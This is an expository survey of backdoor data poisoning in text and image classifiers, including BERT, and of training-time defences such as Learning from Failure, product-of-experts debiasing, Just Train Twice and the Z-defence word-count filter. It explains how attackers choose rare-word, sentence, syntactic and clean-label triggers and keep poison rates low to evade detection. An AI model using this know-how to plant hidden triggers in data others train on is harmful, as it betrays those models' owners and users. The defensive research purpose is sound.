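# Preventing backdoors during training by treating triggers as shortcuts

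## Backdoor poisoning and shortcut learning

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its owner has little reason to suspect a problem. An attacker without access to the model can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the data someone else trains it on. Since about 2021, some defences have treated backdoors as a case of an older problem, shortcut learning, in which neural networks tend to pick up easy but misleading cues instead of learning the intended task. If triggers are shortcuts, methods that prevent shortcut learning may also prevent backdoors.

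Suppose a company gathers 10,000 film reviews from the web, half of them positive, to train a sentiment classifier. An attacker takes 500 of the negative reviews, inserts the meaningless token "cf" into each, and changes their labels to "positive". Those 500 reviews are poisoned samples, the poison rate is 5%, and "positive" is the target label. After training on the whole collection, the classifier handles ordinary reviews about as well as it would have without the poisoning, but it labels a scathing review "positive" if the review contains "cf". The attacker wants a rare token because a common word would also appear in many correctly labeled negative reviews, which would weaken its link to the target label, and because ordinary users would often trigger the backdoor by accident.

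A backdoor attack can succeed on nearly every triggered input while barely reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) inserted rare words as triggers into 5% of SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, and trained the language model BERT on the result. The model gave the attacker's target label to 97.81% of test sentences containing the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences was 90.94%, compared with 91.16% for the same model trained on clean data.

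### What the attacker and the defender can do

The attacker in this setting alters only the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, separates such data-poisoning attacks from those in which the attacker also controls the training process. The second kind matters to anyone who downloads a trained model from an untrusted source, but it needs other defences. Work on text models usually also makes an assumption about the pre-trained model. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, assume that this model is sound and that the poison enters only with the data for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training. They point out that a model backdoored during pre-training could stay vulnerable even if the defender cleaned the fine-tuning data perfectly.

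Attackers have good reason to poison as little data as possible, because a small share of poisoned samples is harder to detect (*A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, 2024). A small share can also be enough for the attack to work. He and colleagues tested a grammatical trigger at several poison rates on QNLI, the task of classifying whether a sentence answers a question. The attack succeeded on 99.1% of triggered inputs at a 20% poison rate, 96.1% at 5%, and 87.1% at 1%, which is 1,000 of 100,000 examples. A defender who deletes most of the poisoned samples may therefore still end up with a working backdoor. Many published experiments use rates of 5% to 20%, but few attackers could alter a fifth of a company's training data.

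The defender controls training, including the architecture, the loss, the order of the data, and when to stop. But the defender does not know the trigger or the target label, and may not know whether an attack has taken place. Liu and colleagues also assume that the defender has no trusted clean data. This makes a defense hard to tune, because nearly every training method has settings that are usually chosen by trying several and comparing the results on trusted examples. Without the trigger, the defender also cannot measure whether the backdoor is present.

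### Kinds of trigger

Backdoor research began with images, where the classic trigger is a small patch of pixels in a fixed place. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) sorts triggers by whether people can see them, whether they belong to the content of the input, and whether the attacker drew them by hand or optimised them for effectiveness. In text, the simplest trigger is a rare word, as in the example above. A fixed sentence inserted into the input works the same way.

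Other textual triggers add no extra words or sentences. In a syntactic attack, the attacker paraphrases each chosen example to fit one grammatical template, such as a subordinate clause, a comma, and then a plain subject and verb, as in "when the lights came up, the audience left". The words are ordinary, and only the construction repeats across examples. Attackers can also use a writing style as the trigger. They can mix trigger types too, using a rare word in some poisoned samples, a sentence in others and the template in the rest, so that finding one trigger does not reveal the others.

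The attacks so far are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to an example and gives it a wrong label. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. In the film-review case, the attacker would add "cf" to positive reviews and leave the labels alone. Someone checking the labels for mistakes would find none.

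### Measuring an attack and a defence

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs to which the model gives the target label. Write $f$ for the model, $X$ for a test input, $Y$ for its correct label, $T$ for the operation that inserts the trigger and $y_t$ for the target label. In slightly simplified form, the definitions of Liu, Tang and colleagues are then

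$$\text{clean accuracy} = P\big(f(X) = Y\big), \qquad \text{ASR} = P\big(f(T(X)) = y_t \mid Y \neq y_t\big).$$

The condition on the right restricts the test to inputs from classes other than the target, because a positive review classified as positive isn't evidence of a backdoor whose target is "positive". Both attacker and defender want high clean accuracy, but the attacker wants a high ASR and the defender wants a low one.

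Even a perfect defence would not reduce the ASR to zero, because a model trained on clean data still makes mistakes. If it classifies a triggered negative review as positive, the error counts as a successful attack. Inserting the trigger can also damage the text and cause more errors. To measure this minimum ASR, He and colleagues trained BERT on clean data and tested it on triggered inputs from four datasets: SST-2, QNLI, OLID (tweets labelled as offensive or not) and AG News (news items in four topics).

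| ASR of a model with no backdoor (%) | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntactic template |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| OLID | 32.6 | 38.5 | 59.0 |
| AG News | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| QNLI | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The clean model's own errors explain most of this wide spread. On AG News it is right 94.6% of the time, and its few errors are spread over several wrong topics, only one of which is the target. On OLID it is right only 84.0% of the time, and the target label was "not offensive", so every offensive tweet it misses counts as a successful attack. The paraphrases raise the figure further on three of the four datasets. He and colleagues suspect that the paraphrasing sometimes corrupts the input, which would make the attack less stealthy than its designers intended.

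An ASR therefore means little without the floor from the same experiment. A result of 35% would be close to perfect for rare words on OLID and a serious failure on AG News. A floor from one paper also can't be used to judge results in another. Liu and colleagues measured floors between 5% and 8% for the three kinds of trigger on the same task, with a tweet collection of about the same size. A different target label could produce a gap of that size. The floor is also only a rough lower bound, since a defended model makes different errors and its ASR can fall slightly below the floor.

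### Why a trigger makes a good shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, and its performance fell to random guessing when the positions changed. In a more realistic case, a classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

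A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between a label and a feature that does not belong to the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut as arising when a model bases its decisions on such a link. Most of these links are accidents of data collection or real regularities that are irrelevant to the task, such as the grass around cows. Steinmann and colleagues class poisoning with the links that someone introduced deliberately.

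Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the misleading link holds in both. It misses backdoors for a similar reason. If the defender tests on a held-out part of the poisoned collection, the triggered reviews carry the attacker's labels, so predictions that follow the trigger count as correct. A clean test set contains no triggers, so it never activates the backdoor. Exposing the backdoor would require triggered inputs with correct labels, which nobody can make without knowing the trigger.

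Networks learn the easy rule even when a better one is available, partly because the training data contains only inputs and labels and does not specify which features should connect them. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, shrinks as the model puts more probability on the given label. Geirhos and colleagues note that this loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and they compare this to the principle of least effort in linguistics. The comparison is apt, but it does not explain what makes one feature easier to learn than another.

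Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ranked features by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. They then built datasets containing both simple and complex features. In one, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph: a zero with a car for the first class, and a one with a truck for the second. Four well-known image architectures all reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the digits made the predictions useless, but shuffling the photographs had no effect, even though one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

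Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more reliable. In a synthetic dataset from the same study, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while several complex features each predicted it every time. Small networks still used only the simple feature and reached just 95% test accuracy, approximately. These results are strong, but the researchers designed the data to produce a clear answer. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations depended on semi-synthetic data because "feature" has no general definition, and they rigorously analyze the bias in networks with a single hidden layer. These findings leave open how extreme the bias is in large models on natural data.

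A trigger such as "cf" has the properties of a shortcut. It is simple, since the model only has to detect one token, whereas judging a review requires handling negation, irony and faint praise. It also appears in the same form in hundreds of examples and predicts the label almost perfectly. Every review containing "cf" in the poisoned dataset is labelled positive, except any unpoisoned negative review that already contained the token. Even a word like "wonderful" is less predictive, because it appears in some negative reviews. He et al. and Liu et al. both used this similarity between triggers and shortcuts to build defences for text models in 2023.

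Triggers are only partly like the easy features in the experiments on simplicity bias. Those features were present in every example, so a network could ignore everything else. A trigger is present in perhaps one example in twenty, and the model still has to learn the real task to get the other nineteen right. It therefore learns the backdoor in addition to the task, which is why clean accuracy survives. In a dirty-label attack, simplicity is also not the only reason the model learns the trigger. The content of a poisoned review points to "negative" but the label is "positive", so the model can lower its loss on the 500 poisoned reviews only by using the trigger or memorising each review. In a clean-label attack, the content already accounts for the label, so the trigger has to compete with it.

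Some triggers are more complex than a rare word. A grammatical template, for example, spans a whole sentence and also appears in some benign text. Whether models learn poisoned samples sooner than clean ones has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence comes from Anti-Backdoor Learning, the 2021 defence that used the idea most directly. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still depends on part of the network learning the poisoned samples early in training.

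### Preventing a backdoor, and dealing with one afterwards

*BackdoorBench* groups defences by whether they act before training, during training, after training or at inference, when the finished model is in use. Before training, the defender can try to find and delete poisoned samples. After training, the defender can try to erase the backdoor, for instance by removing the neurons that seem to carry it or by training further on clean data, if any is available. At inference, the backdoor may stay in the model while a filter checks each input for triggers.

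Filters of that last kind tend to depend on what the trigger looks like. ONION, a well-known example, deletes words that make a sentence improbable according to a separate language model. When Liu and colleagues tested it on SST-2, it cut the ASR of rare-word triggers from 97.81% to 18.75%. The ASR remained at 92.76% for an inserted sentence and 93.31% for the syntactic template, which contains no odd word to delete.

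Prevention during training aims for a model that never learns the link between trigger and target label, even though its training data contains poisoned samples. It overlaps with detection, because many prevention methods identify suspicious samples and then ignore them, give them less weight or train against them. Others train a second, deliberately biased model to learn the shortcut in place of the main model, an idea from research on dataset bias. In principle, these methods work without a description of the trigger, as long as it behaves like a shortcut. They do require control of the training run, so they can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model or rents access to one.

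## Debiasing without knowing the bias, and how a backdoor differs

Some methods from research on dataset bias train two models, a biased model and a main model. Ideally, the biased model learns only the shortcut, and the main model concentrates on what the biased model can't explain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "be different" supervision because training pushes the main model away from the biased one. The biased model can train before the main model or alongside it. The method fails if the biased model learns the real task instead of the shortcut.

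### Making a model biased on purpose

One way to produce a biased model is to change its loss. Write $p$ for the probability that a classifier gives to the label of a training example. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p$. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the loss

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

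As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - p$, which equals the mean absolute error up to a constant factor. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = -p^{\,q-1}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} = p^q \left(-\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta}\right) = p^q\, \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

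Each example's gradient is therefore its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example whose label has probability 0.9 keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient. At a probability of 0.1 it keeps 20%, and at 0.01 only 4%. Examples that the model already fits still have small gradients, because their cross-entropy gradients are close to zero. GCE mainly affects the examples that the model doesn't fit, by weakening the push they would give it under cross-entropy to learn another rule.

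Zhang and Sabuncu designed the loss for a different problem, training on data with wrong labels. Cross-entropy gives extra weight to examples whose labels disagree with the model's predictions. This helps when the labels are right, but it also leads a network to memorise wrong ones. Mean absolute error avoids this but learns very slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. A value of $q$ between 0 and 1 is a compromise between the two losses.

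Because of this origin, whether the biased model learns a backdoor can depend on what it learns first. In a dirty-label attack, every poisoned sample has a wrong label, which is the kind of example that GCE downweights. If the model finds the trigger early, $p$ is high on the poisoned samples and the model keeps relying on the trigger. If it first learns to classify by content, $p$ falls on those samples, and GCE then downweights the only examples from which it could have learned the trigger.

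### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used GCE to build a debiasing method that needs no labels for the bias. They first experimented on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. When the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, a network trained to recognise digits got only 50.34% right on test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96.41% when it was trained on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour instead scored 99.97%, although the digit predicted the colour just as well. Nam and colleagues concluded that a spurious correlation does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task.

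The order of learning differed too. A training example is bias-aligned if the shortcut gives the right label for it, and bias-conflicting if it doesn't. When the bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned examples dropped quickly to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and fell only after the network had fitted the aligned ones.

Learning from Failure trains both models at once. The biased model uses GCE with $q = 0.7$. The main model uses cross-entropy, with each example multiplied by a relative-difficulty weight:

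$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}} + \text{CE}_{\text{main}}}.$$

Suppose the main model splits its probability evenly between two classes, so the label gets 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the biased model gives the label a probability of 0.98, its loss is 0.02 and the weight is about 0.03, so the example has little effect on the main model's training. If the biased model gives the label 0.02, its loss is 3.91 and the weight rises to 0.85.

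On Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, the method raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 50.34% to 74.01%. With 99.5% aligned images, accuracy rose from 35.34% to 63.39%. Most of the benefit depended on the biased model being biased enough. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, the main model reached only 49.90%, no better than a single network, because the biased model had learned part of the real task and no longer separated the aligned examples from the conflicting ones. The weights also need smoothing, so the method uses a moving average of the losses. A follow-up, *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023), proposes a different weighting that avoids such stabilising measures because they distort the weights.

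### The gradient under a product of experts

Another group of methods combines the predictions of the two models instead of weighting the examples. Nam and colleagues mention two from 2019, by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer and by He, Zha and Wang, which were built for language tasks whose biases researchers already knew. A product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to one. Write $b_k$ for the biased model's probability of class $k$, $m_k$ for the main model's, and $z_k$ for the main model's logit, the raw score that the softmax function turns into $m_k$. Then

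$$p_k = \frac{b_k\, m_k}{\sum_j b_j\, m_j} = \frac{\exp(z_k + \log b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + \log b_j)}.$$

The second form holds because the scaling constant in the main model's softmax cancels. The product is thus an ordinary softmax whose logits are the main model's plus the logarithm of the biased model's probabilities. For an example with label $y$, training minimises

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y - \log b_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j + \log b_j).$$

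With the biased model held fixed, the gradient that reaches the main model is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. On the label's own logit the gradient has size $1 - p_y$. Ordinary cross-entropy would give $1 - m_y$. The main model therefore learns from the error of the pair and not from its own error.

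With two classes and a main model that gives each a probability of 0.5, the ordinary gradient on the target label's logit has size 0.5. If the biased model gives the target 0.98, the product is $0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.49$ for the target and $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ for the other class. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the target 0.98, so the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.02. If the biased model gives the target 0.5, the combined probability is also 0.5 and the gradient doesn't change. The table also covers the case where the biased model is confidently wrong, and includes the corresponding values for Learning from Failure.

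| Biased model's probability for the label | Gradient size, ordinary training | Gradient size, Learning from Failure | Gradient size, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

Both methods give almost no weight to examples that the shortcut explains and the most weight to examples that contradict it. After training, the developer discards the biased model and uses the main model alone. If the two models train together on the product, the same gradient reaches both sets of logits, so something else, such as using a smaller network for the biased model, has to steer the shortcut into that model. The 2023 defence DPoE applies a product of this kind to backdoors, and the honeypot defence uses a small classifier in the lower layers of a language model to absorb the trigger.

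Nam and colleagues argue that weighting examples generally works better than altering predictions. Their evidence is one comparison on Colored MNIST, where their own weights reached 74.01% and the combination rule from an earlier method, RUBi, reached 52.41%. RUBi masks the main model's predictions and is not a product of experts (PoE), so the comparison provides little evidence about PoE.

### Triggers that imitate natural bias

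These methods can work on backdoors only if a trigger affects a model in much the same way as a natural bias. In *Backdoor for Debias*, Wu, He and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding a trigger to 5% of the training images in two standard datasets and changing the labels of only some of those images to the target. As the relabeled share grew, the accuracy gap between clean and triggered test images widened gradually. A backdoor can therefore vary in strength, as other spurious correlations do.

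They then compared triggers with real biases in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, on 67 yes-or-no tasks in which gender or age was correlated with the answer. They added either a red or a blue trigger to every training image. In the gender tasks, the share of images with a red trigger matched the share showing men, among both "yes" and "no" images, but the researchers assigned the triggers without regard to gender. They measured bias by the Equalized Odds gap, which averages two differences between groups, one in the rate of correct "yes" answers and one in the rate of correct "no" answers. The gap between red and blue images was close to the gap between men and women.

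The two effects could also cancel each other. For the label "attractive", Wu and colleagues gave test images of men the trigger that stood in for women, and gave images of women the trigger that stood in for men. The gap fell from 25.83 to 2.79 points, and accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 75.92% to 77.95%. With age as the bias, the gap fell from 20.18 to 4.69 points and accuracy barely changed. Adding the right trigger requires knowing a person's gender or age, so the full method trains a second model to reproduce the corrected outputs on images without triggers.

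These experiments are good evidence that a trigger and a natural attribute influence predictions in the same way when their statistics are similar. In the CelebA tests, the researchers made the statistics match by putting a trigger on every image and pairing each colour with both answers. An attacker puts the trigger on only some images and pairs it with a single answer.

### No example contradicts the trigger

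Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes some bias-conflicting examples, which they consider realistic for natural data. Colored MNIST contains a few digits in the wrong colour, and a collection of bird photographs will include a duck on a lawn. But a poisoned dataset usually contains no triggered example with its true label, except by accident. In the film-review case, no review labelled negative contains "cf", so the model has no evidence that "cf" is irrelevant to the label.

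Suppose 100 training images share an ordinary shortcut, and 98 of them have the label it suggests. A well-calibrated biased model gives that label a probability of 0.98. If the main model gives it 0.5, the PoE gradient from each of the 98 images pushes the main model's logit for the label up with a strength of 0.02, for a total of 1.96. Each of the two exceptions pushes it down with a strength of 0.98, also for a total of 1.96. These cancel, so the gradient doesn't push the main model to use the shortcut.

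With 100 triggered reviews, all labelled positive, the upward push at the same confidence is 2.00. This is much weaker than the 50 of ordinary training, but nothing offsets the push towards the target label. Only making the biased model more certain can reduce it further. At a probability of 0.9999, the total drops to 0.01. Protection against a backdoor therefore depends on how completely the biased model learns the trigger, whereas with an ordinary bias the exceptions also provide a correction.

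The lack of exceptions also helps the defender. Every bird photograph has a background, so the main model needs the exceptions to learn that the background doesn't matter. But it doesn't need to learn that "cf" is irrelevant if reviews containing the token get no weight in training. Dropping all the bias-aligned images from Colored MNIST would leave 1% of the data, whereas dropping all the poisoned reviews would leave 95%, and the model can learn the whole task from those.

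### Rare but highly predictive

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, offer a way to describe this contrast. They separate the magnitude of a bias, meaning how strongly a feature predicts the label, from its prevalence, meaning how much of the data contains such a feature. For a feature $a$, the magnitude is the divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples that have the feature:

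$$\rho_a = \text{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big).$$

The prevalence is the share of examples with a feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold, $\sum_{a:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a)$. Examples without any such feature are bias-neutral, a third category alongside bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples.

Bias is high in both magnitude and prevalence in standard debiasing benchmarks because their designers gave every example a misleading feature. Kuang and colleagues examined two natural datasets: COCO, a large set of web photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and COMPAS, a set of risk scores for convicted criminals that is known for bias against African Americans. Even with a low threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the benchmarks. The magnitudes were also generally much lower, though some features in COCO are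 fairly strongly biased.

A backdoor is an extreme case of a bias that is strong but rare. After the poisoning, 55% of the 10,000 film reviews are positive, but all those with "cf" are. The divergence is infinite because no negative review contains the token, while the prevalence is only 5%. Kuang and colleagues also tested strong and rare biases. In their version of Colored MNIST, one colour out of ten predicted a digit with 98% reliability, and the other colours were free of strong bias. However, none of their datasets contains poisoned samples, and they don't compare these biases to backdoors.

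| Accuracy on balanced test images (%) | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure, with target features destroyed for the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias in all colours | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Strong bias in one colour | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| Weak bias in all colours | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| No bias | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

Learning from Failure helped only in the first row. In the others it lowered performance by more than 20 points, even where there was no bias to remove. Kuang and colleagues traced the drop to the bias-neutral examples. When these make up most of the data, the biased model learns the real task from them, its loss on them falls, and the weight formula then gives them little weight in the main model's training. In a poisoned dataset the clean samples are the neutral ones, so a defender who applied the method unchanged would risk a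 large drop in clean accuracy. Some of the backdoor may survive too, because a biased model that learns the task is less likely to specialise in the trigger.

The last column shows their remedy. They shuffle the patches of an image or the words of a sentence before the biased model sees it. This damages the features needed for the task, so the biased model can learn little except the shortcut. The remedy closed nearly all of the gap on Colored MNIST. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut is a type of image damage such as fog or blur, it recovered 8.9 of the 11 points lost with a strong and rare bias. Against a backdoor, shuffling words would leave a token such as "cf" intact but would break up a syntactic template. The remedy would therefore tie the defence to certain kinds of trigger, which unknown-bias methods are supposed to avoid.

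### Upweighting the mistakes

The wrong labels in a dirty-label attack cause the most serious trouble for methods that train harder on mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest of these. The developer first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples that it misclassifies, the error set $E$. A second model then trains from the start on the same data with those examples counted $\lambda$ times:

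$$J = \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(x,y).$$

The first model serves as the biased model, and early stopping replaces the special loss. On Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, the hardest group is waterbirds on land. This group makes up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set, and the error set contains 87.5% of the group. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%, compared with 78.0% for Learning from Failure. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare, it rose from 47.2% to 81.1%.

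Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the stopping point and $\lambda$ using a small validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and 44.1% for Learning from Failure. A backdoor defender, who doesn't know the trigger, has no equivalent validation set.

Even with good settings, the method can help the attacker. If a triggered review has negative content and a positive label, any model that judges the content and hasn't learned the trigger will get it wrong, so the review enters the error set beside the genuine exceptions. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They poisoned 1% of the training images in Waterbirds and CelebA with a dirty-label backdoor and ran Just Train Twice. They also ran a version with all poisoned samples removed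 from the error set by hand, so these samples stayed in training but got no extra weight. Their attack success rate counts test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it.

| Just Train Twice on poisoned data (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples in the error set | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| Smallest genuine group in the error set | 94.6 | 96.7 |
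| Well-represented groups in the error set | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| ASR | 20.4 | 97.7 |
| ASR with poisoned samples kept out of the error set | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The method picked out the poisoned samples slightly more reliably than the images it was designed to find. On CelebA the extra weight turned an attack that hardly worked into one that almost always did. The comparison isolates the effect of the upweighting but doesn't give the success rate under ordinary training, where no images get extra weight. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues report consistent results with other poison rates, a larger network and networks trained from scratch. GEORGE, a method that groups examples by their internal representations and favours the small clusters, had the same weakness on Waterbirds, with an ASR of 15.8% against 0.4%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not test Learning from Failure, but its weights also rise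 with the biased model's loss, so it would have the same problem whenever the biased model fails to learn the trigger.

They also prove that the problem can be unavoidable for methods that select examples by their loss. In a two-class task, suppose that the first model is most confident on landbirds over land and gives them the correct label with an average probability of 0.95. If an attacker copies pictures from this group and flips their labels, the model gives the new labels an average probability of 0.05. If a genuine group averaged only 0.03, flipped copies of it would get 0.97, and the model would fit those mislabelled pictures better than any correctly labelled group. They assume that this doesn't happen, because poisoned samples are few. Under this assumption, the attacker's pictures have a lower average probability than every genuine group.

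To get from averages to single examples, the theorem needs the model's probabilities to vary little within each group. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ be the average probabilities for a genuine group and for the poisoned samples, and let both have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. A randomly drawn poisoned sample has the higher loss with probability above $1 - \epsilon$ if

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}} - 1}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_c - \mu_p}{2}.$$

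For 90% certainty and a difference of 0.5 between the averages, $\sigma$ can be at most about 0.06, which is a tight requirement. A more important limit is that the poisoned pictures in the theorem have flipped labels but no trigger, so the result describes a model that can't distinguish them from clean pictures. Once the first model has learned the trigger, it classifies the poisoned pictures as the attacker wants, so they drop out of the error set and the argument no longer applies.

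Removing hard examples instead of upweighting them stops some attacks but lowers accuracy on rare groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, a defence that removes training samples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. On a tenth of CelebA, it held the backdoor's ASR to 0.1%. Worst-group accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped the defence from deleting images of under-represented groups. Combining EPIc with the upweighting methods didn't solve this problem. Settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many rare images for the upweighting to help, and looser settings left poisoned samples for it to amplify.

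Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect defences that look for easily learned samples to spare rare groups. They also argue that these defences would fail against realistic attackers, because a trigger that appears in only a few samples isn't easy to learn. They ran no experiments on such defences. The grammatical trigger that still worked at a 1% poison rate doesn't confirm or refute their argument, because we can't tell from a success rate measured after training when the model learned the trigger. Determining that requires the loss on the poisoned samples at each stage of training.

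## Finding trigger words by their correlation with a label

A defender can also search for the trigger before training any model, by counting how often each word occurs with each label. In the film-review example, the defender would find that all 500 reviews with "cf" are labelled positive. In 2023, He and colleagues published Z-defence, a filter based on this kind of count. It scores words and grammatical structures in the training data and deletes the examples that contain the most suspicious ones. Training then proceeds as usual.

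### A test for words that predict too much

The score comes from research on accidental bias in language datasets. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. Even "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. If two labels are equally common, then each should go with half of the examples containing any given word. This is the null hypothesis, and the z-score measures how far the data depart from it:

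$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples that contain the word, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected under the null hypothesis. He and colleagues set $p_0$ to the label's share of the whole training set. The denominator is the standard deviation of $\hat{p}$ under the null hypothesis, so a z-score of 3 means that $\hat{p}$ is three standard deviations above $p_0$.

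If $p_0 = 0.5$ and a word occurs in 300 examples, the denominator is $0.5/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.029. If all 300 examples have the target label, $z$ is $0.5/0.029$, or about 17.3. If 60% of them have it, $z$ is about 3.5. A word that occurs in three examples, all with the target label, has a $z$ of about 1.7, which is well within the range of chance. Without the correction for $n$, every word that occurs once would look like a perfect predictor.

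The correction also raises the scores of common words. A word that occurs in 7,500 examples, 60% of them with the target label, also scores 17.3. The z-score measures how strong the evidence for a link is, so even a weak link can score highly if the word is common enough. Gardner and colleagues found that in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, the common words "for" and "to" had the highest z-scores for "neutral".

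For a trigger that always occurs with the target label, the formula reduces to $z = \sqrt{n(1-p_0)/p_0}$. In the poisoned film reviews, 55% of which are positive, "cf" has a z-score of about 20.2. With 30 poisoned reviews instead of 500, its z-score would be about 5.4, so a smaller attack produces a weaker signal for the filter to detect.

A standard significance test would flag far too many words. Gardner et al. tested all 28,000 words in SNLI with a strict correction for the number of tests, which puts the cut-off at a z-score of about 5, and a very large number of words still exceeded it. He et al. instead compare each word's score with the distribution of all the scores and set the cut-off about 18 standard deviations from the mean. This cut-off would equal a z-score of 18 only if the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as chance alone would produce. Naturally predictive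 words widen the distribution and push the cut-off higher.

He et al. chose the cut-off of 18 through preliminary experiments. On SST-2 and QNLI with the syntactic trigger, error rates changed little at higher cut-offs. They count it as an advantage that the defender needs no poisoned dataset for tuning, but they chose 18 using datasets they had poisoned themselves. That value may not suit a much smaller dataset or a rarer trigger.

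### What the filter counts and deletes

He and colleagues score lexical and syntactic features. The lexical features are single words. The syntactic features are paths through a tree that a parser builds by dividing the sentence into nested phrases. Each word's path runs from the top of the tree down to its part of speech, for example from the root through a noun phrase and an adjective phrase to an adverb. The path leaves out the word itself, so sentences with different vocabulary but the same construction share paths.

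The Z-Token version uses only words, and Z-Tree uses only paths. Z-Seq, the default, applies Z-Tree and then applies Z-Token to the remaining examples. Each version shortlists extreme features and deletes the training examples that combine one of these features with the label it predicts.

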